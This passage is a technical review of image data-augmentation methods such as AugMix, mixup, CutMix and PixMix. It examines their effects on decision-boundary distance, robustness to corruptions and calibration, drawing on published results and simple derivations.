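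In this experiment, "blending" covers both averaging the three chains and mixing the result with the original image, so the table cannot show which matters more. Removing the consistency loss also changes how the network uses the label. Without that loss, the network learns to predict the original label from blended images, whereas full AugMix applies the label only to the unblended image. The last improvement, from 13.1% to 11.2%, therefore reflects both the consistency loss and the change in how the label is used.

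Random chains of operations also did better than a learned policy. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to find good combinations of operations. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) puts this search at more than half a year of computing on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. After Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions, AutoAugment's policy gave an error of 23.9% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 17.0% for random chains. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoAugment, which had optimised its policy for clean accuracy and with the full list of operations.

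When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of mixup, which blends images of different classes, the error rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that the extra mixing may make manifold intrusion more likely, where an altered image resembles a class other than its label. Changing AugMix's own settings, including the number and length of the chains and the mixing parameter α, did not substantially change the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C.

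### Methods that keep the label

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaces AutoAugment's learned policy with two numbers, N and M. For each image, the method draws N operations with equal probability from a list of 14 and applies them in sequence, all at strength M. The user tunes N and M on held-out images, after which they stay fixed. With N = 2 there are 14² = 196 possible sequences. Cubuk and colleagues found that wider networks needed stronger distortions. Larger training sets did too, although one would expect small sets to need more regularisation. They suggest that strong distortions of a small set may leave too little signal to learn from.

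Müller and Hutter's TrivialAugment needs no tuning. It applies one random operation to each image, at a strength drawn uniformly from 31 levels. The strength varies from image to image, as in AugMix, but TrivialAugment has no chains, blending or consistency loss. Müller and Hutter note that most automatic augmentation methods, including theirs, aim for accuracy on clean images, while AugMix aims for robustness. PyTorch's versions differ in strength accordingly, with TrivialAugment rotating images by up to 135 degrees and AugMix, at its default severity, by up to about 7.

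Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, use neural networks to distort training images. Their method, DeepAugment, passes an image through a network that normally outputs another image, such as one that compresses and reconstructs pictures or one that raises their resolution. As the image passes through, DeepAugment randomly changes the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or flipping their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that no simple operation on pixels would produce. They used each of two networks to make a distorted copy of the training set, then trained the classifier on both copies and the original images. DeepAugment also works with untrained networks and can be combined with AugMix.

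*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with pictures from outside the training set. These pictures are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. PixMix starts with a training image, which it alters with one random operation half of the time. It then runs zero to four rounds of mixing, each of which adds or multiplies in either a newly altered copy of the training image or one of the collected pictures. The mixing weights need not add up to 1, so the result, unlike an AugMix blend, can lie outside the range between the images. The mixture keeps the original label because a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

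PixMix uses about two operations per image on average. AugMix uses an average of six operations and at most nine for each blend, and it makes two blends of each training image.

### Methods that change the label

Mixup combines two training images and their labels in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

where each label y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The weight λ, unrelated to the λ in the AugMix loss, comes from a Beta distribution, as m does in AugMix. If λ is 0.6, a dog mixed with a cat gets the soft label 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

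The cross-entropy for that soft label is lowest when the network predicts 0.6 and 0.4. Mixup's soft labels, which AugMix does not use, therefore train the network to be less confident on mixtures and to change its prediction gradually along the line from one image to another.

AugMix and mixup both average pixels, but averaging seems to help them for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues got none of mixup's gains when they mixed only images of the same class, so those gains appear to depend on mixing images from different classes. They also found no further benefit from mixing three or more images with Dirichlet weights. AugMix uses Dirichlet weights to mix only versions of a single image, and this mixing still adds 3.9 points on CIFAR-10-C.

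CutMix (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes part of one image into another instead of averaging the two. It replaces a random rectangle in one image with the same region of the other and splits the label between their classes in proportion to area. For a CIFAR image with λ = 0.6, the rectangle is about 20 pixels on each side, covers about 40% of the image and gives the pasted image's class a 0.4 share of the label. Yun and colleagues argue that CutMix images look more natural locally than mixup's transparent overlays and, unlike Cutout's, contain no blank area.

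Labels weighted by patch area can misrepresent what the mixed image shows. A patch from a cat photograph may contain only grass, yet if it covers 40% of the image, it still adds 0.4 to the label for cat. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, warn that random replacement can remove the important parts of an image and mislead the network. Their method uses the gradients of the network's loss to find those parts, then mixes the images so that they remain visible.

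| Method | What it randomises | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Operations, strengths, chain lengths and blending weights | Original; applied only to the unblended image |
| RandAugment | Operations; their number and strength are fixed | Original |
| TrivialAugment | One operation and its strength | Original |
| DeepAugment | Damage to an image-to-image network | Original |
| PixMix | Operations, outside pictures, number of rounds and weights | Original |
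| mixup | Partner image and blending weight | Mixed by blending weight |
| CutMix | Partner image, and size and place of the patch | Mixed by area |

### AugMix in common software

The consistency loss adds a lot of computation because the network has to process three images for every one in the training set. Several common versions of AugMix leave it out. PyTorch's version is a transformation that takes one image and returns one blend, so anyone who wants the full method has to make a second blend and add the loss. By default, the transformation also includes brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations, which Hendrycks and colleagues excluded to keep the test corruptions out of training.

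MosaicML's training library, Composer, omits AugMix's consistency loss because of the computational burden. In the library's documentation, MosaicML reports that blending alone raised clean ImageNet accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the full method in the original paper. Preparing the blends made training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model. Composer's example settings also include operations that overlap with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and MosaicML warns that with these settings the benchmarks no longer test unfamiliar corruptions.

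Wightman's version includes the consistency loss, but by default it also applies label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. This lowers the confidence that minimizes the cross-entropy, so the confidence of a network trained with these defaults reflects both AugMix and label smoothing.

Published comparisons can differ in the same way. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained their AugMix baseline without the consistency loss, which they say needs at least three times the memory per batch. Their AugMix results therefore measure the blending step alone. In the original ablation, blending alone had an error of 13.1% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 11.2% when the consistency loss was included.

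## Whether augmentation enlarges decision regions

The argument that augmentation enlarges decision regions has three premises:

1. The network gives every altered copy of a training image the same label as the original.
2. The copies surround the original, so there are copies beyond it in every direction.
3. The points between the copies take the copies' label.

If all three hold, the image sits inside a solid block of its own label, and its distance to the decision boundary is at least the radius of the largest ball centered on it that fits in the block. The region has grown only if an ordinary network mislabels part of that block. This is plausible, since Paiton and colleagues found that decision boundaries lie close to test images in many directions. But the argument is about training images, and any benefit must carry over to images the network has not seen.

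### Label changes along image sequences

The best evidence that AugMix networks keep their labels on altered images comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on perturbation sequences. If the label changes between two neighbouring frames, the path between them has crossed a decision boundary. The table gives averages over four network designs on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean error | Mean flip probability |
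|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| mixup | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| AutoAugment, restricted operations | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 1.6% |

At these rates, a standard network changes its label about once in 23 comparisons and an AugMix network about once in 63. Cutout and CutMix lowered the error on clean images but made label changes more frequent, so augmentation does not always reduce them.

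Flip probability is how often a classifier's prediction changes between successive frames as an image is gradually altered. It was lower with AugMix than with adversarial training, even though adversarial training is known to move the nearest decision boundary farther from the image. Flip probability is therefore a poor guide to how far away the nearest boundary is. It depends on where the boundaries lie along particular paths, such as gradual brightening or a sideways shift.

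On ImageNet, AugMix reduced the mean flip rate (measured relative to AlexNet's) from 57.2% to 37.4%. Patch Uniform, included for comparison, fills random patches of the training images with uniform noise.

| Perturbation | Standard | Patch Uniform | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 57 | 32 | 46 |
| Shot noise | 55 | 25 | 41 |
| Motion blur | 62 | 50 | 30 |
| Zoom blur | 65 | 52 | 47 |
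| Snow | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Brightness | 65 | 57 | 46 |
| Translation | 43 | 40 | 25 |
| Rotation | 53 | 48 | 32 |
| Tilt | 57 | 49 | 35 |
| Scaling | 49 | 46 | 33 |

Training with noisy patches helped most against noise and little against translation or rotation. AugMix, which translates and rotates its training images, cut the flip rates for translation and rotation by about 40%, but the rate for Gaussian noise by only 19%. Each method seems to have moved the decision boundary farther from the images mainly in the directions of the changes used in training.

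AugMix's largest gain was on motion blur, which is not one of its operations. But averaging an image with a shifted copy of itself smears it somewhat, so the blends may resemble motion blur.

### Copies that belong to another class

Giving an augmented copy the original's label only helps if that label is still correct. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a network that learns to classify it as a 6 has enlarged the region for 6 by shrinking the region for 9. Hendrycks and colleagues call this manifold intrusion, a term from earlier work on mixup. In their example, swapping an image's colours makes a bird look like a different species.

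AugMix keeps its chains of augmentations short and blends the result with the original image, which limits the risk that the label becomes wrong. It cannot eliminate this risk, because some images can change less than others before their labels become wrong. A small rotation is harmless for most photographs, but a small change of colour may make two similar birds hard to tell apart.

Manifold intrusion also shows why a larger decision region is not always better. The ideal region for an image ends where its class ends, and some images lie close to that boundary.

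### How many copies surround an image

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) calculated how many augmented copies are needed to guarantee that no training image lies on a decision boundary. They define the margin as the smallest L2 distance from any original training image to a decision boundary. They assume that training returns a classifier that labels all originals and copies correctly, but not which one, so a guarantee must hold for whichever of these classifiers has the smallest margin.

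Enclosing a point takes at least three other points in a plane, four in three dimensions, and d + 1 in d dimensions. With fewer augmented copies, a flat decision boundary can pass through the original image while all its copies stay on the correct side.

For linear classifiers, Rajput and colleagues prove that a positive margin requires at least d + 1 added points in total. The same number is enough to guarantee the best possible margin, but only if the points are placed using knowledge of where the best boundary lies. Ordinary augmentation makes limited changes to existing images, and under that restriction some data sets need at least one added point for every training image.

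A nonlinear boundary can bend around each image separately, so enclosing one image does little for the others. The analysis for nonlinear boundaries covers "respectful" classifiers, which give all points between nearby training points of the same label that label too. For some data sets, these classifiers need about d + 1 copies of every training image.

| Classifier and copies | Copies needed | With CIFAR's dimensions and training set |
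|---|---|---|
| Linear, copies placed anywhere | d + 1 in total | 3,073 |
| Linear, copies within a fixed distance of the originals | One per image, for some data sets | 50,000 |
| Respectful, copies within a fixed distance of the originals | About d + 1 per image, for some data sets | About 154 million |

The theorems concern two classes, so the last column only indicates the scale. In their longest CIFAR runs, Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each pass used two blends of every image and one randomly flipped and cropped version, for a total of 600 versions per image. Even if all 600 were different and lay around the same original, they would be far too few to enclose it in 3,072 dimensions.

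Fitting the augmented copies of an image does not guarantee that the decision boundary has moved away from that image. AugMix networks may still have a positive margin, because gradient descent does not select for the worst classifier that fits the data, and the copies of one image may influence the boundary around others.

Adding random noise is also an inefficient way to surround an image. Suppose every copy lies at distance r from its original, in a random direction. Rajput and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guaranteed margin of a linear classifier is no more than

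r · √( (2 ln n + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d ),

where n is the total number of copies. With 20 million copies, d = 3,072 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.12r. Copies at distance 1 would thus guarantee a margin of at most 0.12, because hardly any of them point straight at the boundary.

Longer noise vectors guarantee a larger margin, provided the noisy copies of the two classes remain separable. With noise of the right length, on the order of d² copies per image guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible margin, where d² is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR image. If the noise is too long, the copies of the two classes mix and no linear classifier can fit them all, which is a simple form of manifold intrusion.

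### Stretching a region in two dimensions

A decision region can grow considerably without moving the boundary nearest to a training image. Suppose a classifier gives each point the label of the nearest training point, with one image of class A at (0, 0) and four images of class B at (0, 2), (0, −2), (6, 0) and (−6, 0).

The boundary runs halfway between A and each competing class. The region of class A is therefore a rectangle that extends 3 units to either side of A and 1 unit above and below it, with an area of 12.

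Adding two copies of the A image, shifted horizontally to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), moves the boundary along the horizontal axis out to the midpoint between 3 and 6. Directly above the original, the boundary stays where it was because the nearest training points are still (0, 0) and (0, 2).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary to the left and right | 3 | 4.5 |
| Boundary above and below | 1 | 1 |
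| Boundary distance | 1 | 1 |
| Area of the region | 12 | 45 |

The area almost quadruples because the region also widens around the two copies. The classifier would be much more stable on shifted images, but an attacker would still need a change of only length 1. The copies lie on a line through the original, so they do not surround it.

Neural networks do not necessarily behave like this classifier. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez et al. (2020) found that small changes to training images in some directions can greatly alter the decision boundary in perpendicular directions. Augmentation could therefore move the boundary even in directions in which it does not change the images.

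### The directions that AugMix covers

Once AugMix has chosen its operations, at most twelve continuous random numbers determine a blend. Up to nine are the strengths of the operations. Two more set the weights of the three chains, since the third weight follows from the other two, and the last sets the original image's share of the blend. The average total is about eight, because chains average two operations each and two of the nine available operations have no adjustable strength.

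As these numbers vary, the blends form a set with at most twelve dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. AugMix can choose its three chains in 819³ ways, or about 549 million, and each choice gives another such set. Together, these sets still have no volume in the full space, just as a finite number of lines cannot fill a page.

The blending step adds another restriction. With the operations and their strengths fixed, every blend is a weighted average of the original image and the outputs of the three chains. The blends therefore lie in a tetrahedron with these four images as its corners, or in a flatter shape if some of the images coincide. Because the original is a corner, the blends from a single set of chains cannot surround it.

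AugMix might not need to cover every direction if the network is sensitive to only a few. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on 100-dimensional data in which the two classes differed along only one dimension. The median distance from the samples to the decision boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 when they searched only the other 99. Networks trained on ImageNet were also more sensitive to smooth, low-frequency changes than to fine, high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even across frequencies, which suggests that the network used information from all of them.

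Those distances also depended on the training data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the network became largely insensitive to changes at those frequencies. Augmentation could have a similar effect if it made a feature an unreliable predictor of the class, since the network would then be less likely to place a boundary along it. But AugMix's operations were not chosen to disrupt the particular features a network relies on, so they may leave many of those features intact.

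Some evidence suggests that AugMix's effect extends beyond its own operations. Hendrycks and colleagues added 1,024 wave patterns, one at a time, to the CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary Wide ResNet misclassified more than 80% of the images for some high-frequency patterns. The AugMix network was much more robust to medium and high frequencies and remained robust to low ones. Each test used the same pattern for every image, but the nearest decision boundary may lie in a different direction for each image.

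### Coverage and flat minima

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a general theory of why augmentation improves robustness. A minimum is a setting of the network's parameters at which the training loss is no higher than at any nearby setting. It is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss.

Their theory assumes that, for some radius γ, an augmentation method's copies have positive probability density at every point within γ of the original image. AugMix does not literally meet this condition, because its blends occupy a set with no volume.

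The first theorem relates changes in the image to changes in the parameters. For small changes, the network's output is approximately linear in both. If the image moves by δ, the output changes by Jₓδ, and if the parameters move by Δ, it changes by J_θΔ, where Jₓ and J_θ are the matrices of derivatives. A network has far more inputs than outputs, so for any small Δ there is normally a δ with the same effect:

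Jₓδ = J_θΔ.

The length of the required δ is at most the length of Δ times the largest singular value of J_θ, divided by the smallest singular value of Jₓ. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured these two values as 52.56 and 0.20, a ratio of about 263. Low loss throughout a ball of radius γ around each image therefore guarantees low loss only for parameter changes of length up to γ/263.

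The second theorem compares networks that fit the original images perfectly with networks that also fit every point in the balls around those images. It compares only the worst cases: the least flat minimum in the second group is at least as flat as the least flat minimum in the first. The proof relies on a hypothetical network that fits the training images but no other points, however close, and training may never produce such a network.

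The third theorem gives an upper bound on the error on a new kind of data. One term in the bound shrinks as the covered radius grows. Another is the largest difference between any event's probability under the training distribution and its probability under the test distribution. This difference is close to 1 between clean and heavily corrupted images, because almost all the corrupted images are visibly degraded and almost none of the clean ones are. The bound then allows almost any error rate.

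If a network fits every point of a ball around an image, the ball already lies inside the decision region, so none of the three theorems is needed to show that the region is large. The theory assumes this coverage, but anyone arguing that augmentation enlarges the region has to show it.

Yoo and Yoon measured the L2 distance between images and their altered copies to check how closely real methods match this assumption. The table gives the share of CIFAR-100 copies within various distances of the original. StyleAug uses a neural network to change an image's visual style.

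| Distance | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | StyleAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24% | 0.60% | 0.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.05 | 1.07% | 0.60% | 0.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.10 | 2.02% | 0.61% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.50 | 9.93% | 3.78% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

AugMix had the most copies near the original at every distance except the smallest. On ImageNet, where the images have many more pixels, 0.05% of copies were within a distance of 20 from the original for both AugMix and DeepAugment. Within 50, the shares were 3.17% for AugMix, 3.11% for DeepAugment, 1.69% for PixMix, 1.04% for RandAugment and 0.08% for StyleAug.

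These figures show the copies' distances from the original images but not their directions. AugMix's share grows almost in proportion to the distance, as expected from its last step, which shortens the change to the image by a random factor between 0 and 1. Blending every image with the same grey square would produce a similar pattern, but would cover only one direction around each image.

Yoo and Yoon then measured the flatness of the trained networks in three ways. Lower values mean a flatter minimum.

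| Training method, CIFAR-100 | Copies within 0.5 | PAC-Bayes measure | Low-pass measure | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation method | – | 179.92 | 2.37 | 8.98 |
| AugMix | 9.93% | 155.74 | 1.87 | 8.35 |
| RandAugment | 3.78% | 151.15 | 1.67 | 7.95 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 136.07 | 1.40 | 8.00 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 71.56 | 2.38 | 13.49 |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 135.48 | 3.39 | 42.82 |

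The three methods with a noticeable share of nearby copies gave flatter minima than the baseline on every measure, as the theory predicts. But of those three, AugMix had by far the most nearby copies and the least flat minimum. DeepAugment had almost no nearby copies, yet its minimum was by far the flattest on the PAC-Bayes measure.

Combining methods gave another result that is hard to explain by coverage. Yoo and Yoon expected little benefit from combining DeepAugment and StyleAug, since neither produces copies close to the original. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the combination had an error of 53.5%, compared with 62.3% for DeepAugment alone and 70.9% for StyleAug alone. Variety among copies farther from the original seems to matter too.

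### The space between the copies

A network can label two altered copies of an image correctly and still mislabel a point between them. Linear classifiers cannot make this error, because any point between two points on the same side of a flat boundary is also on that side. Rajput and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks often keep the same label along straight lines between images of a class, but this is not guaranteed. AugMix trains on some of these intermediate points because it averages altered copies.

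Mixup trains on points along the lines between images of different classes, and the label has to change somewhere along each line. Yang and colleagues prove that a two-class network with zero mixup loss has the best possible boundary thickness in a worst-case sense.

On a line from an image of one class to an image of another, the lead is the probability of the second class minus that of the first. A network that fits mixup perfectly has a lead of 2t − 1 after a fraction t of the way, so the lead rises steadily from −1 to 1. Four intervals of width 0.5 cover this range, and each takes up exactly a quarter of the line.

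No other network can give all four intervals more than a quarter of the line, because their total would exceed the whole line. The steady change therefore makes the thinnest interval as thick as possible. A network that assigned full confidence to one class for the first 49% of the line and to the other for the last 49%, with a steady change in between, would give each interval only 0.5%. The same reasoning works for equal intervals of width 1/c, where c is any whole number greater than 1.

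The theorem requires zero loss at every point on every line between training images, which Yang and colleagues say takes "infinite capacity" in some sense. They leave open whether a network that fits mixup only approximately comes close to the optimum. CIFAR-10 has about 1.1 billion pairs of training images from different classes. In 200 epochs with one mixture per image, a network trains on 10 million mixtures, so fewer than 1% of the lines between these pairs contribute any point to training.

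Manifold intrusion may also make a perfect fit impossible. If a third training image lies on the line between two others, mixup's target at that point can contradict the third image's label.

The best boundary thickness also doesn't imply that the boundary is far from the images. Yang and colleagues point out that a network whose prediction swings back and forth between the classes along a line can have the same overall thickness, even though some of its boundaries are closer to the images. They prefer mixup's solution because it avoids these swings. Lower confidence may also explain some of the extra thickness they measured in mixup networks.

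The theorem does not extend to AugMix, which has no targets between classes.

### Evidence on boundary distance

No study appears to have directly measured the distance between images and the decision boundaries of AugMix-trained networks. The existing measurements cover other kinds of training. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracked the average distance from image to boundary during training on small greyscale images and found that adversarial training increased it. The L2 distance also grew, even though the attacks used in training were limited in L∞.

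Attack results roughly indicate how far the decision boundary is from an image, because a successful attack shows that the boundary lies within the attack's perturbation budget. Schwinn and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment against a set of strong attacks, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The two methods may have changed the decision regions, but they did not move the nearest boundary beyond the budget for any test image.

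Yoo and Yoon found a small difference in favour of AugMix under a weaker L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the AugMix network classified 29.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 22.3% for the network without an augmentation method. Part of this gap comes from the AugMix network's higher accuracy on clean images, which was 95.6% compared with 90.3%. Among the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the AugMix network still classified 30.7% correctly under attack, compared with 24.7% for the other network.

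The attack had a nominal budget of 0.5 but took only 20 steps of length 0.0125 from the original image, so it could move at most 0.25. An image that survived may therefore still have had a boundary well within the budget. Under an L∞ attack, the order reversed: 0.4% of images survived for AugMix and 1.5% for the baseline. These results suggest that if AugMix moves the nearest boundary outwards at all, the shift is small and depends on the norm.

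## What augmentation does to confidence

Confidence depends on the logits, not on where the decision boundaries lie, so a larger decision region would not by itself make a classifier more confident. How training changes the logits depends on the target for the altered copies. RandAugment and TrivialAugment give each copy a hard label, which puts all the probability on the original image's class. AugMix uses a consistency loss, and mixup uses soft labels.

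### Hard labels

For an image with a hard label, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The loss is zero only at p = 1, which the softmax cannot reach with finite logits. Scaling up the logits therefore keeps lowering the loss even after the network labels every training image correctly.

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tracked VGG-16, an older network design, as it trained on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on validation images levelled off while its confidence kept rising, so it ended up overconfident.

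Training on altered copies with hard labels pushes the network toward high confidence over more of the input space, but it can also limit confidence. Suppose strong distortions make some cats and dogs indistinguishable, and 80% of the resulting images come from cats. If p is the predicted probability of "cat", the average loss on these images is −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.8, so the network learns to be 80% confident on these images even though each label assigns all the probability to one class.

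Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that training on copies with Gaussian noise makes confidence fall gradually with distance from each training image. This is doubtful with hard labels, because distant copies get the same label as near ones. If two images of different classes are a distance s apart and each has many noisy copies, the prediction with the lowest expected loss at the first image has a logit margin of s²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.05, which the paper used for CIFAR-10, this prediction's confidence is 88% if the images are 0.1 apart and 99.97% if they are 0.2 apart. Confidence rises further at points beyond the first image, away from the second.

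Their direct evidence on confidence comes from a small network and two sets of points in a plane, where Gaussian noise produced smoother confidence contours. On MNIST, noise also reduced the average gradient of the loss from 0.0609 to 0.0244. However, this gradient also shrinks when correct predictions become more confident. Label smoothing, which limits confidence, had the largest gradient of all the methods, at 0.2289.

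### A consistency loss

AugMix's consistency term is zero whenever the network makes the same prediction for the original image and its two augmented versions, however confident that prediction is. The confidence therefore depends on the cross-entropy for the original image. If all three predictions are identical and give the correct class probability p, the full loss is −ln p, which is lowest at p = 1. Training therefore tends to make the predictions agree at high confidence, provided the network can recognise the blended images.

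If the classifier can't become more confident on the blends, this limits its confidence in the original. The table shows the prediction for the original that minimises the AugMix loss when the predictions for both blends are fixed at a given probability, for two classes and a weight of 12.

| Probability of the correct class, both blends | Best probability for the original |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
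| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

With cross-entropy alone, the best probability would be 100% in every row. In real training the predictions for the blends change too, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. The consistency loss ties the network's confidence on clean images to how well it handles altered ones, which can raise or lower that confidence.

### Soft labels

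Mixup lowers confidence more directly, because its targets divide the probability between the labels of two images. The dominant image makes up 75% of the mixture on average when the mixing weight is uniformly distributed (α = 1), and 90% when α = 0.2.

A network that fitted mixup perfectly would still be fully confident on unmixed images. But at α = 1, only one mixture in ten takes more than 95% from a single image, so the network rarely trains on nearly clean images and may be less confident on them. In the geometric description given by *Pushing Boundaries* (2024), the network's internal features for a mixture lie between those of the two classes, and the features of some clean test images are likely to lie there too.

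Thulasidasan and colleagues separated the effect of mixed images from that of mixed labels by blending images as usual but giving each blend the hard label of its dominant class. Mixup then no longer improved calibration. With soft labels, overconfidence, measured only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, fell steadily as α increased. The expected calibration error was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, and rose at higher values because the networks became underconfident.

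In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with a Wide ResNet. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

| Training | Average dominant share | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95.6% | 2.6% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| mixup, α = 0.2 | 90% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 80.8% | 1.8% |
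| mixup, α = 1 | 75% | 96.5% | 5.3% | 80.9% | 5.5% |

Stronger mixing slightly improved accuracy but lowered confidence too much. *Co-Mixup* (2021) also found that ordinary networks were overconfident and mixup networks underconfident. In its tests, mixup raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 3.9% to 17.7% but lowered it on ImageNet from 5.9% to 1.2%. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) shows that averaging the predictions of several mixup networks can make the underconfidence worse.

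### AutoLabel

Hard labels are most questionable for strongly distorted copies, because even a person may be unsure what the image shows. Qin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with five operations and gradually raised their maximum strength. With hard labels, accuracy on clean images dropped significantly as the distortions got stronger.

Their remedy, AutoLabel, learns how certain each label should be.

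1. Sort the altered copies into groups by how far they are likely to be from the original. For AugMix, three chain lengths and five ranges of the blending weight give 15 groups.
2. After each epoch, alter a set of held-out images in the same ways and measure accuracy, confidence and calibration error for each group.
3. Lower the group's target probability for the correct class if the network is overconfident on that group, and raise it if it is underconfident. The size of the step is a constant times the calibration error. The target stays between the group's accuracy and 1, and the other classes share the remaining probability equally.

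Suppose the network is 70% accurate and 85% confident on one group, so its calibration error is 0.15. With a constant of 0.02, the target falls from 1 to 0.997 after one epoch. If the gap stayed the same, the target would fall to 0.85 after 50 epochs.

Qin and colleagues applied AutoLabel to a simplified AugMix that uses a single chain and trains on the blends with hard labels. Their baseline therefore tests hard labels more than it tests AugMix's usual loss. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results.

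| Labels for the blends | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 81.1% | 4.5% | 64.3% | 10.9% |
| Equally smoothed | 81.3% | 2.6% | 64.6% | 6.5% |
| AutoLabel | 81.9% | 1.8% | 65.5% | 4.2% |

Ordinary label smoothing achieves about two-thirds of the reduction in calibration error, so most of the benefit comes from lower certainty in general. Matching certainty to the distortion accounts for the rest and for most of the gain in accuracy. On ImageNet the benefit was smaller. Calibration error fell from 1.5% to 1.4% on clean images and from 4.9% to 4.2% on corrupted ones. The benefit grew when Qin and colleagues trained on only part of ImageNet.

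AutoLabel measures distance by chain length and blending weight, not by which operations the chain contains. Two copies in the same group can therefore get the same target even if one is much harder to recognise.

### Average confidence on clean images

Hendrycks and colleagues did not report the average confidence of their AugMix networks, but it cannot differ from accuracy by more than the RMS calibration error, which they did report. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard networks had an average accuracy of 94.6% and a calibration error of 5.7%, so their average confidence was between 88.9% and 100%. The AugMix networks had 94.9% and 3.6%, which puts their average confidence between 91.3% and 98.5%, so AugMix could have raised or lowered it.

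If a network is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. For any other network, this sum is an upper limit on average confidence. The table applies this calculation to Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks.

| Training | Clean: accuracy + ECE | Corrupted: accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.5 + 6.1 = 85.6% | 52.0 + 17.6 = 69.6% |
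| One random operation, hard labels | 82.0 + 4.1 = 86.1% | 63.0 + 13.0 = 76.0% |
| Simplified AugMix, hard labels | 81.1 + 4.5 = 85.6% | 64.3 + 10.9 = 75.2% |

Assuming all three networks were overconfident throughout, augmentation hardly changed their confidence on clean images. Calibration improved because accuracy moved closer to confidence. On corrupted images, confidence rose by about six points, but accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points.

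Results on ImageNet are similar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The original network had an accuracy of 76.19% and a calibration error of 3.62%, and the AugMix network had 77.63% and 1.88%. A network's average confidence can be no higher than its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is 79.8% for the original network and 79.5% for the AugMix network. If the original network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was equal to that limit, so the AugMix network cannot have been more confident on average.

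These calculations are indirect, and confidence could have increased slightly if the ordinary network was underconfident in some bins. But the calculations do not support the idea that augmentation makes classifiers substantially more confident on clean images.

### Calibration on clean and corrupted images

The best evidence for AugMix's effect on calibration is Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. The table gives the RMS calibration error, averaged over four network designs.

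| Training method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment, restricted operations | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

AugMix had the lowest average error on both clean and corrupted images. Its advantage on clean images ranged from 3.2 points for the All Convolutional Network to none for ResNeXt, which had an error of 3.0% with or without it. On corrupted images, AugMix lowered the error of all four network designs.

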